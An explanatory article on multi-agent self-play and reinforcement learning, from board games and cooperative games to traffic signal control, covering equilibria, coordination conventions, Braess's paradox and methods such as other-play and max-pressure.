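# Training traffic control and similar real-world systems by multi-agent self-play in simulation

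## What self-play is and how a policy is trained in a simulator

In self-play, a computer program learns a game by playing against copies of itself and improving from the results. Programs trained this way came close to the best human players at backgammon in the 1990s and passed them at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in the 2010s. Their success led researchers and journalists to propose the same method for systems that many people share, especially road traffic. A traffic simulator would replace the board, and simulated traffic signals, speed-limit signs or cars would replace the players. These simulated players could train on far more traffic than any city would offer for experiments before engineers try the result on a street.

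Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical reward over time. Researchers also use the term self-play for training in which copies of the program share a road without trying to beat one another. This looser use is common in work on driving, and it affects how much a traffic engineer can infer from the success of self-play at Go.

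### One signal learning alone

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a standard textbook, calls the decision-maker the agent and everything outside its control the environment. For example, the agent could be a single traffic signal at a crossroads. Every few seconds it receives an observation, such as the number of cars waiting on each approach, which approach has green, and how long it has been green. The agent then takes an action, either keeping the current green or switching. A few seconds later the simulator returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number that the designers have defined. A simple example is minus the number of waiting cars.

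A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Formally, a policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in situation s. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, a long formula with many thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means changing these weights.

The agent's objective is the reward it collects over time, which can differ sharply from the reward it collects next. A game of chess ends, so one can simply add up its rewards. Traffic goes on, and a plain sum could grow without limit. The textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* therefore defines the discounted return:

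Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … = Σ γᵏRₜ₊ₖ₊₁, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each later reward a little more. Suppose ten cars wait on a side street while the main road has green. If the signal keeps the green, the reward is −10 at every step. If it switches, the main road briefly stops as well, so the first reward is −14, but after that only four cars wait at any time and the reward is −4 at each step. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts, so keeping the green is better. With γ = 0.9, the return is −100 for keeping the green and −50 for switching. The two returns are equal at γ = 0.4, and switching is better for any higher γ.

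The signal starts without such a table of consequences. It acts almost at random, and the training program shifts the weights so that actions with good returns become more likely. To judge which returns are good, most methods also learn a value function, which estimates the return to expect from each situation. By the Bellman equation, the value of a situation equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the situation that follows. A program can therefore correct an estimate after every step by comparing it with the next one, without waiting until the end of the day.

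This training takes an enormous number of attempts, and most of the early ones are bad, so it is done in a simulator. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, describes learning in simulation as a way to substitute computing power for real-world data. He adds that it works only where the simulation represents the actual task realistically enough, which he expects to be harder for group social behaviour than for a robot moving in physical space. Traffic involves a good deal of both social behaviour and physical movement.

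Designers also need to choose the reward carefully. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and might find ways to capture them even if it loses the game. The text advises rewarding what the designers want achieved and leaving the means to the learner. This is easy in chess, where the goal is to win.

### Several agents at once

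A city has many signals, and cars leaving one travel on to the next. This can be modelled as a Markov game. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the general form with a set of agents, a set of world states, the probability of each next state given all the agents' actions, a discount factor and a distribution of starting states. The definition also includes, for each agent, a set of actions, a set of possible observations and a reward function. At each step, every agent receives its own observation, usually a small part of the full state, and chooses an action using its own policy. The simulator applies all the actions together, advances the world one step and sends each agent its own reward. With one agent that sees the whole state, the Markov game reduces to the single-signal case above.

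The rewards determine the type of game. In a zero-sum game, such as Go, the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In a fully cooperative game, all agents can share one reward, as when every traffic signal in a district is scored on the district's total delay. Any game that is not zero-sum is general-sum. Most interactions between road users are general-sum games that mix cooperation and competition. For example, two merging drivers both want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first.

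Game theorists look for equilibria in such games. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. It can still be bad for every player. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Zhang and colleagues use, two prisoners serve two years each if both stay silent and seven each if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner serves one year and the other serves eight. Each prisoner serves less time by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve seven years.

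Learning becomes harder when the other agents are learning too. Suppose signal A learns to release its queue early because signal B, one block on, is then green. If B, which is also learning, moves its green, A's experience is out of date. The same action after the same observation now brings A a different reward, although the road hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues call the environment non-stationary from each agent's point of view, and they link this to trouble with convergence and stability. Learning also becomes harder as the number of agents grows. Ten signals with two choices each have 1,024 joint actions at every step, and if they all receive one district-wide reward, it is hard to tell which signals' actions contributed to it.

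### The self-play loop

In a two-player contest, self-play turns the problem of the other learner to advantage. The loop runs as follows.

1. Start with a network whose weights are random.
2. Let that network choose the moves for both sides, or give one side to an earlier copy. Some randomness in the moves keeps the games from all being the same.
3. Play to the end and record the positions, the moves and who won.
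4. Change the weights so that the network predicts the results better and chooses the winning side's kind of move more often.
5. Play the next games with the new weights, and go on.

Self-play needs no human examples because the rules of the game determine who won. It also supplies opponents of suitable strength. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and learns little about which of his moves were less bad than others. Against an equally weak copy of himself, he wins about half the time and can learn from the difference between his wins and losses. The opponents also get stronger as the network improves. When the network finds a trick, its opponent has the same trick in the next round, and the network is then rewarded for countering it.

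A policy that always trains against its latest copy can go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it can switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without becoming stronger. Zhang and colleagues organise the field around remedies for such problems. In their general framework, the program keeps a population of policies and trains a new one against opponents sampled from it. The program then adds the new policy to the population, tests the members against each other, and updates the probability of sampling each opponent. The simplest form of self-play, in which the opponent is always the newest copy, is a special case of this framework.

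### TD-Gammon and AlphaZero

The first famous success was a backgammon program. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a network that estimated the chances of each outcome from a given position. It scored every legal move for whichever side was to play and chose the best. After each move, the training rule adjusted the estimate for the earlier position towards the estimate for the later one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. Play was very poor at first. With both sides moving at random, games could last several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human play.

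With only the raw position as input, a network with 40 internal units still reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. That was roughly the level of Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and had hand-made inputs for expert concepts. When Tesauro gave the self-taught network those same inputs, it became much stronger. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players in 1991, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. *TD-Gammon*, a page of MIT course notes, puts the training at 1.5 million games. The strongest version therefore used human knowledge, though not human games, a detail that accounts often omit. After the program's analysis favoured a different way of playing certain opening rolls, tournament players largely gave up a move that experts had preferred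 for 30 years.

Tesauro attributed part of the success to the dice, which kept forcing the network into positions it would not have chosen. In a game without chance, he warned, a program might explore only a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works well enough against itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. He also cautioned that it may not be possible to simulate the entire environment in uses outside games, and he recommended starting with problems where most of it can be simulated.

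AlphaZero, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, removed the hand-made inputs and the dependence on dice. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and a network with random weights. For a position s the network puts out two things: a list p of probabilities for the possible moves, and a number v, its forecast of the result. A look-ahead search then tries 800 continuations, guided by p and v, and returns a better list of move probabilities, π. Both sides play from π. When the game ends with result z (−1, 0 or +1), the program adjusts the weights θ to reduce

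l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts. The second pulls the network's initial move probabilities for a position towards those produced by the search, and the last keeps the weights small. The network thus learns from the search, and because it also guides the search, the search improves as the network does.

AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess in 9 hours, 24 million of shogi in 12 hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours. Training was this fast because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated games at the same time. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish, then a champion chess program, and eight to Elmo, a champion shogi program. In the fuller evaluation in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), it played 1,000 games against Stockfish with three hours allowed per game, winning 155 and losing six.

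AlphaZero's training method was general, but its networks were not. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. The method also relies on exact knowledge of the rules, since the search uses them to compute the position each move leads to. A traffic simulator has to rely on assumptions about how drivers will respond to a signal, and there are no fixed rules to check those assumptions against.

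### One policy for many agents

In Go, it is natural for one network to play both sides. A hundred traffic signals can also share a network through parameter sharing, which means using one set of weights for many agents and feeding each agent its own local observations. Two signals with identical weights still act differently because their queues differ. The experience of all hundred junctions trains the same network, which can then run a junction that was not in the training set if the layout is similar enough. The inputs must distinguish agents with different jobs, so designers often add the number of lanes or an identifying label. Each signal's neighbours still change during training, because every update to the shared weights changes all the agents at once.

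A second technique, called centralised training with decentralised execution, deals with that more directly. The full state of the simulation is available during training, so designers can build a central evaluator, a value function that takes in the observations, and sometimes the actions, of all the agents. Each agent's policy still receives only what its own junction could detect. If B changes the timing of its green light and cars queue at A, the evaluator can use the information about B to lower its forecast, so A's action is penalised less. After training, engineers discard the evaluator, and each signal runs on its own detectors without needing a link to the rest of the city.

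To update the policy's weights, many traffic and driving systems use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017. The program first runs the current policy for a while and records the results. For every action, it then computes an advantage, which is how much better or worse things went than the value function predicted. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If it changes the policy too much at once, a batch of lucky results can ruin a policy that was working, and the ruined policy then collects useless experience. PPO therefore limits how much the program can gain by changing an action's probability. Suppose the old policy switched the green with probability 0.40 and switching turned out well. With a common limit of 20 per cent, the program gains nothing by raising that probability above 0.48 on the same data.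 It goes over the batch a few times, discards it and collects a new one with the updated policy. The same method can train one signal, a thousand cars that share a policy, or competing agents.

### Two senses of self-play

In the narrow sense, self-play is training in which an agent improves by competing against current or past copies of itself. TD-Gammon and AlphaZero are clear examples. Hwang uses this sense when he limits self-play to tasks where competition between two agents generates the data the learner needs. He distinguishes it from learning in simulation, which requires no opponent.

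In the broad sense of self-play, every agent in the simulation acts by the same shared, still-learning policy, whether or not the agents compete. The narrow sense requires competition. Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) use the broad sense in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, for simulators in which "a single policy controls all vehicles". The reward they describe can encourage a car to reach its destination, keep to its lane and avoid collisions, none of which requires another car to fail. Zhang and colleagues define self-play as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. Read literally, that definition would include these cars too, though their framework refers to opponents throughout. Some games, such as Capture the Flag, involve both cooperation within a team and competition between teams.

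| Set-up | How the interests stand | Narrow sense | Broad sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Go players with one network | Zero-sum | Yes | Yes, if both sides use the newest weights |
| Many simulated cars with one policy | Partly shared, partly opposed | No | Yes |
| Many signals with one policy | Usually cooperative | No | Yes |
| One learner among scripted cars | Depends on the reward; the other cars do not learn | No | No |

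The first row includes a condition because some programs train against older copies of themselves. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, generated its games with the best player so far, and a new version took over only after beating it by a margin of 55 per cent. Traffic signals that share one policy fit the broad sense of self-play, but "cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning with parameter sharing" describes them more exactly. If each signal has its own weights, even the broad sense no longer fits. In the last row, the other cars follow fixed formulas, for instance for how closely to follow the car in front, so the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Learning is easier because these formulas don't change during training, but the learner's surroundings also never become more demanding than the programmer made them.

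Progress also shows up differently in these set-ups. A board-game program scores about even against an equal copy of itself at every stage of training, so those results don't measure its strength. Silver and colleagues therefore tested theirs against other programs, including Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi. When a thousand simulated cars share one policy, their scores can all rise together. The rising average shows that they have become better at driving among copies of themselves, which is a different skill from driving among people.

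## The proposal to move self-play from games to roads, and whether the theory carries over

### Capture the Flag and the 2019 proposals

The idea that game-playing programs might lead to better traffic reached a wide public at the end of May 2019, when *Science* published DeepMind's work on Capture the Flag. In this mode of the video game Quake III Arena, two teams run through a maze, and each tries to carry off the other's flag while guarding its own. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their starting point. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the paper, describes agents that received only the screen image and the game points. The maps changed from game to game, so memorising one did not help.

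DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents together instead of relying on plain self-play, which Jaderberg and colleagues thought could be unstable. A matchmaking program picked team-mates and opponents of similar skill, which kept the results uncertain enough to be worth learning from. Each agent also had its own internal reward, which weighted events such as picking up a flag, and the training program shifted these weights towards whatever won matches. Weak agents copied strong ones. According to IEEE Spectrum, an agent did so when its chances of winning fell below 70 per cent of another's.

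*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's own account, charts the agents' skill over 450,000 training games. The population overtook strong human players after about 180,000 games. An agent trained by plain self-play on wins and losses alone stayed close to random play, and one with additional hand-made rewards levelled off below strong humans. In a tournament with 40 people, the population's agents won more often than the humans, and participants rated them more collaborative than human team-mates.

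The proposal about traffic came from the press. Engadget's *DeepMind AI uses teamwork to defeat human 'Quake III' players*, drawing on a report in *The New York Times*, suggested that skills from complex games could serve warehouse robots that need to work together and could lead to a way for self-driving cars to "navigate heavy traffic en masse". PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* reported that DeepMind planned to eventually apply its agents to problems such as self-driving cars and robot-guided surgery. In their own account, Jaderberg and colleagues did not propose applying their work to traffic. They made the more general claim that their training framework assumed little about the structure of the game and should therefore suit a wide variety of multi-agent systems.

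The same coverage included doubts. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, who was not involved in the work, told *The New York Times* that the agents were not really collaborating, because each one only responded to what it observed in the game and none of them communicated. MIT Technology Review warned against extrapolating from a narrowly defined game, and Jaderberg himself expected more advanced uses to take a long time. IEEE Spectrum reported that two professional game testers studied one complex map, worked out which routes the agents preferred, and were beating them after six hours of practice. In the main test, testers had won only a quarter of their games after twelve hours of practice.

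Riedl's objection is weaker for traffic than it first appears, because drivers rarely talk to each other. They communicate by edging forward or slowing down, and agents can learn such signals. The harder problem is whether a driver the agent has not trained with will interpret them the same way.

Traffic-signal researchers had taken up multi-agent training earlier. Marco Wiering presented *Multi-agent reinforcement learning for traffic light control* at a machine-learning conference in 2000, and *Model-based graph reinforcement learning for inductive traffic signal control* (2022) still cites it. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (2019) appeared two months before the *Science* paper. As their titles indicate, the 2000 and 2019 papers propose multi-agent reinforcement learning, which needs no opponent, so they do not depend on an analogy with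 Go. Some later work on signals does draw on the games. *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View* (2022), for example, cites DeepMind's paper on StarCraft II, a war game.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites superhuman play in games as a reason to think that self-play could make simulated road users more reliable. It adds that most of those successes came in variants of zero-sum games, whereas driving is probably general-sum and involves many agents. Because of this difference, most of the theory that justifies trusting self-play in board games does not apply to driving.

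### What the theory guarantees in a zero-sum game

The central result is the minimax theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928. It covers two-player zero-sum games with a finite number of strategies. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average payoff when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y, where either strategy may involve chance. Then

maxₓ min_y u(x, y) = min_y maxₓ u(x, y) = v

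The left side is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee against any opponent, and the right side is the lowest average to which the second player can hold the first. By the theorem, the two are equal, and v is their shared value. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0, and a player guarantees it by choosing among the three moves at random, with equal probability.

A pair of strategies that achieves this is called an equilibrium, and finding one is the goal of self-play. A program that has found one gets at least v against any opponent, even one it knows nothing about. It also doesn't matter which equilibrium the program found, because equilibrium strategies in these games are interchangeable. The first player's half of one equilibrium and the second player's half of another also form an equilibrium, with the same value. If two laboratories trained programs separately and each found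 an equilibrium, the programs would therefore still be in equilibrium when they played each other.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates what happens to this safety when the players' interests coincide. In its zero-sum example, a program picks the branch of a small game that is worth 3 against a perfect opponent. The human opponent errs, and the program gets 7. In its cooperative example, both players receive the same payoff, and the program picks the branch that would give them 8 if its partner played perfectly. The human also errs in this game, and both get 1, the worst possible result.

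Even in zero-sum games, the theorem does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. The simplest form of self-play can cycle through rock, paper and scissors indefinitely, and DeepMind's agents had evidently not learned an unbeatable strategy, since testers beat them by studying their routes. The theorem also covers only two-player games, while a road has hundreds of players whose interests partly agree.

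### Two cars at a crossing

Suppose two cars reach an unmarked crossing at the same time, and each can go or yield. If one goes and the other yields, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both yield, neither moves and each gets 0. If both go, they crash and each gets −10.

| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **Car 1 yields** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

If car 2 goes, car 1 does better by yielding (a payoff of 1 rather than −10). If car 2 yields, car 1 does better by going (2 rather than 0). The same holds with the cars exchanged, so the game has two equilibria in which neither car randomizes: car 1 goes and car 2 yields, or the reverse.

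In a third equilibrium, each car chooses at random. Suppose car 2 goes with probability p. Car 1 then averages −10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 12p by going, and p by yielding. If one of these were larger, car 1 would always choose it, so they must be equal. Setting 2 − 12p = p gives p = 2/13, or about 15 per cent. Both cars go, and crash, in (2/13)² = 4/169 of meetings, about 2.4 per cent, and both yield in about 72 per cent. Each car averages 2/13, roughly 0.15, compared with 1.5 in either of the other equilibria if the cars take each role equally often. Even so, neither car can improve its average by changing its behaviour alone.

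The two better equilibria have a different defect, which is that cars trained separately can settle on different ones. To reach either equilibrium, cars that share a policy need some cue that tells them apart, such as which of them is on the right. Suppose two firms train their cars by self-play in separate simulators. At firm A, early random moves favour the car on the right, and the policy settles on "right goes first". At firm B, it settles on "left goes first". Each firm's cars average 1.5 among themselves, the best possible, and no test inside either simulator would reveal a fault. When a car from A meets a car from B, both go and crash if A's car is on the right, and both yield if it is on the left. The average is −5. Unlike in chess, equilibrium strategies here aren't interchangeable.

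*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) examines which learning method independent designers should agree on if their agents will have to work together without having met, and gives self-driving cars from several firms as an example. At a real crossing, traffic law often supplies a convention for who goes first, and a designer can write it into the simulator. The law gives less guidance on a street narrowed by parked cars or in a dense merge, where drivers settle the order among themselves.

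### Braess's paradox

Agents can also agree on what to do, play a perfect equilibrium and all be worse off for it. In the standard example, which goes back to the mathematician Dietrich Braess in 1968, 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same destination every morning by one of two routes. The northern route begins with a narrow road that takes n/100 minutes when n cars use it, and continues on a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers divide equally, 2,000 on each route, and everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

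The city now opens a link between the midpoints of the two routes that takes almost no time to cross. A driver can use it to take the northern narrow road and then the southern one. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, which is better than 45. Each driver therefore saves time by choosing both narrow roads, whatever the others do. All 4,000 do so, and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, 15 more than before the link opened. No driver can shorten it by switching alone, because going back to one of the old routes would take 85 minutes.

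If the drivers were navigation agents, each rewarded for a shorter trip, successful training would lead to the 80-minute travel time. The designers would see the policies converge, which is a good sign in a zero-sum game. Here it would show only that no agent could do better by changing its policy alone.

### What a shared team reward changes

An obvious remedy is to reward all agents for reducing total travel time. In the Braess network, a planner minimising the drivers' combined time would send 500 of them over the link and split the other 3,500 evenly between the old routes. Each narrow road would then carry 2,250 cars and take 22.5 minutes. The average trip would take 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the link opened and far less than 80 minutes.

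Under this plan, though, the 500 drivers on the link take 45 minutes and the rest take 67.5. Any other driver could save more than 20 minutes by switching to the link, so the plan holds only while every car follows the shared policy or something such as a toll keeps the others off the link. A team reward influences the agents trained with it, but the human drivers around them still choose roads for their own reasons.

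Training on the team reward, the two cars' total payoff, also has limited benefit at the crossing. If the cars have no cue to tell them apart and each goes with probability p, the average payoff per car is 3p − 13p². Training on the total would lower p from 2/13 to 3/26, where this average is highest. Crashes would fall from 2.4 to 1.3 per cent of meetings, but the average payoff would rise only from 0.15 to 0.17. With a cue, "right goes first" and "left goes first" both earn the maximum total of 3, so separate training runs can still settle on different rules.

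A warehouse suits the method better than a road does. One company owns all the robots, so it can give them a common reward and install the same policy in each. On a road, nobody has that much control over all the vehicles, and most of the other drivers are people. The 2026 MIT News article *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* described a learned system that decides at every moment which robots get the right of way. Discussing the system, Han Zheng said that in very large warehouses even a 2 or 3 per cent gain in throughput can have a huge impact.

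### Self-play agents with human partners

Carroll and colleagues tested how such agents perform with human partners. They built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, and both receive the same 20 points. Neither cook can gain at the other's expense, so any failure must come from poor coordination or lack of skill.

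The researchers trained one set of agents by self-play and another in a population, as DeepMind had done. They also recorded people playing together, about 16 games for each of five kitchens, and trained a simple model to imitate them. They then trained a third set of agents with this model as the partner. For testing, they built a second imitation model from recordings they had held back.

The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but their scores fell sharply with the test model, and they struggled to do as well as a plain imitator of human play. The population-trained agents had the same trouble. A clumsy partner limits any team's score, but that does not explain most of the drop, because an agent trained directly with the test model scored far higher with it.

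The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent. The agents that had trained with a human model did best in three of the kitchens and about as well as the top alternative in the other two. The difference was significant overall but smaller than in the simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adjusted to them, which the imitation model could not do.

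One of the kitchens, where a corridor runs in a ring around a central counter, resembles a traffic problem. The self-play agents usually needed both cooks to go round in the same direction, clockwise for some parts of the task and anticlockwise for others. People had no such preference, and the agents kept walking into them until the human gave way. In the game this wastes a few seconds, and an average score can hide it because the human adapts, but on a road even the first collision matters.

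These results seem to conflict with Capture the Flag, where people liked having the agents on their team. Carroll and colleagues point out that a partner who aims fast and accurately can win matches without much coordination. They also say their own results might have arisen because each agent trained in a single kitchen. An agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general habits that a person could follow.

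Self-play can still be a useful starting point. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) trained an agent by self-play in many kitchens. They used its weights to initialize a model of human play, then corrected the weights using recordings of people playing. They reasoned that people are closer to optimal than to random, so the model needs scarce human data only to learn how people fall short of optimal. In simulated tests, agents trained with these models were better partners than agents trained by self-play alone. Work on driving policies uses human data in a similar way.

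A shared reward can also leave out what the human partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. A person who dislikes onions starts on tomato soup, and an agent trained for the team score disrupts the plan. The agent has learned the reward correctly, but its training included no partner who would accept a lower score to avoid onions.

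### Other-play and more varied partners

Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no human data. They start from a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 and the last is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, because that earns 1 in training. But nothing distinguishes the nine, so agents from separate runs choose different ones, and two strangers picking among them at random earn 1/9, about 0.11, on average. The sensible choice is the lever worth 0.9, because it is the only one both can identify.

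Their method, other-play, leads agents to such choices. During training, the program randomly swaps interchangeable parts of the game in what each agent sees. Suppose left and right are interchangeable at the crossing. An agent following "right goes first" then meets one following "left goes first" half the time, and the policy's average score falls from 1.5 to −1.75. Swapping left and right doesn't change "whoever arrived first goes", so that policy still averages 1.5 as long as the order of arrival is clear.

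Hu and colleagues tried this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and depend on hints from their partners. A perfect score is 25. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. In one pair, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to get its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as a request to play the second card. Other-play raised the average between runs to 15.32. Adding an extra task, predicting which cards were playable, raised it to 22.07, with almost no drop in the agents' scores with their own partners.

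Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and they lost all their lives in 45 per cent and 85 per cent of those games respectively. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training, so how well an agent scores with others from its developer's own training runs is a poor guide to how well it will play with people. The sample was small, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

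Other-play requires the designer to list everything that is interchangeable. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes finding this list as computationally hard and instead uses a series of policies, each of which learns the best reply to the one below. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, with no level averaging more than 2.5 when paired with agents from other runs. Cui and colleagues trained all the levels together and got results competitive with other methods, including when paired with a program that imitates human play.

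Deciding what belongs on the list for a road would also require judgement. Left and right are interchangeable in the geometry of a crossing but not under traffic law, and an agent that treats them as equivalent ignores a convention that human drivers already share.

Another approach is to vary the training partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to handle several deliberately different conventions and tested it against three alternatives with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only that agent beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found in a study with 40 people that training with varied, imperfect partners also helped. Scores with people were still generally lower than scores between agents, which the paper attributes to differences in how well the participants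 knew the game.

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha and colleagues properly tested the alternative explanation that Carroll and colleagues raised in 2019. They trained a self-play agent in a great many generated kitchens, and it cooperated with new partners, including people, in kitchens it had never seen. They concluded that the low opinion of self-play in cooperative games needed revising.

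*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a limit to this. In a simple task where two agents must choose the same one of two goals and meet there, agents trained across many layouts handled new layouts well but did worse with a new partner. Varied surroundings alone had not stopped them from forming private conventions. The paper's method first trains a population of self-play agents across many environments and keeps copies from early, middle and late in training, so the pool includes beginners. A new agent then trains with this pool, again across many environments, and also practises predicting what will happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner. When both the layout and the partner were new, this agent scored about twice as high as agents trained on varied layouts alone.

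They also tested the new agent in Overcooked with 73 people, each of whom played 200 steps with each of six kinds of agent, in kitchens the new agent had not trained in. It had the highest average score of the six, and participants rated it the most adaptable. It had trained only with partners that came from self-play, so people were also new to it.

This is better evidence for self-play with people than anything available in 2019, but it comes from two-player cooking tasks in which both players share the same goal. An equivalent for roads would need a pool of simulated drivers with different habits and skill levels, and its designers would have to check that pool against real drivers in the city where the cars would run.

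## How traffic signals learn together in simulation

Traffic signals suit shared training better than cars do. One road authority often runs every signal in a district, so it can install the same policy at each junction and reward all the signals for the same thing, as a warehouse company can with its robots. The signals then never have to coordinate with another developer's policy. The shared policy must still outperform simpler control methods, some of which are hard to beat.

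### Conventional signals and max-pressure

A signal cycles through phases, which are sets of movements that can have green together without conflict, such as both directions straight ahead on the main road. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods*, describe the usual ways of timing them. A fixed plan repeats the same phases for the same number of seconds, which engineers calculate from traffic counts. Along a main road, they can delay each signal's green by the time a car takes to drive from the previous signal, which creates a "green wave". A vehicle-actuated signal detects cars and extends its green while they keep arriving, up to a maximum. Adaptive systems such as SCOOT and SCATS adjust the timings of many signals together. SCATS, for example, measures how much of each green the traffic used and picks the best match from a set of prepared plans.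 Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, note that such systems do worse when traffic departs from the patterns their designers assumed, as it does after a crash.

The max-pressure rule, which Pravin Varaiya published in 2013, needs no forecast of traffic and no central computer. Each signal compares the queue before the junction with the queue on the road those cars would enter. *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (2026) gives the pressure of a phase a as

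P(a) = Σ max(0, q_up − q_down), summed over the movements that phase a releases

Here q_up is the number of cars waiting to make a movement and q_down is the number queued on the road ahead. The signal gives green to the phase with the highest pressure, holds it for a minimum time and then recalculates the pressures. For example, the queues at a crossroads might be as follows.

| Movement | Cars waiting | Cars queued ahead | Difference |
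|---|---|---|---|
| Northbound | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Southbound | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Eastbound | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Westbound | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The north–south phase has a pressure of 1 + 1 = 2 and the east–west phase has 4 + 4 = 8, so the rule gives green to east–west, although almost twice as many cars are waiting on the north–south road. Suppose each road ahead has room for nine queued cars, and ten seconds of green can release five cars from each approach. A north–south green would then move only three cars before the roads ahead filled up, while an east–west green would move all nine cars waiting there.

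Varaiya proved that, under the assumptions of his model, the rule maximises the number of cars a whole network can handle, even though each signal uses only local information. Learned controllers have used his idea of pressure, but the proof covers only his rule.

### What a signal observes and what it can do

A learning signal usually observes its queues, the state of its lights, and the number and speed of approaching cars. In the example above, a signal that observed only its own approaches could not tell whether the roads ahead were full or empty, so it would have no reason to prefer east–west. Pei and colleagues give each signal 79 numbers, of which 64 describe traffic on its own approaches and 15 describe the current phases and timing of the signal and its four neighbours.

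Such observations often require better sensors than a junction has. Wei and colleagues point out that a detector loop under the road registers only the cars that pass over it, and that many junctions have no working loops. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter, 2025) assumes that cameras or connected cars can provide a full count of vehicles back to the previous junction.

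*FutureLight* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for cars that have not arrived yet. In the paper's example, two cars are waiting on the north–south road and one on the east–west road, but four more will reach the east–west approach within about 30 seconds. An ordinary learner gives green to north–south because more cars are waiting there, although east–west is the better choice. The program uses drivers' planned routes, for instance from navigation services, to estimate which lane each car will reach and when. It adds this forecast to both the observation and the reward.

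The forecast depends on what the signals do, so every phase change can make it outdated. Xu and colleagues therefore recalculate only the journeys that the change affects and stop once they have the information they need. For their New York network, this cut the recalculation time from 48 minutes to 0.6 minutes. They report that FutureLight consistently improved signal performance and trained more than 30 times faster. A city using it would need a steady supply of data on drivers' routes.

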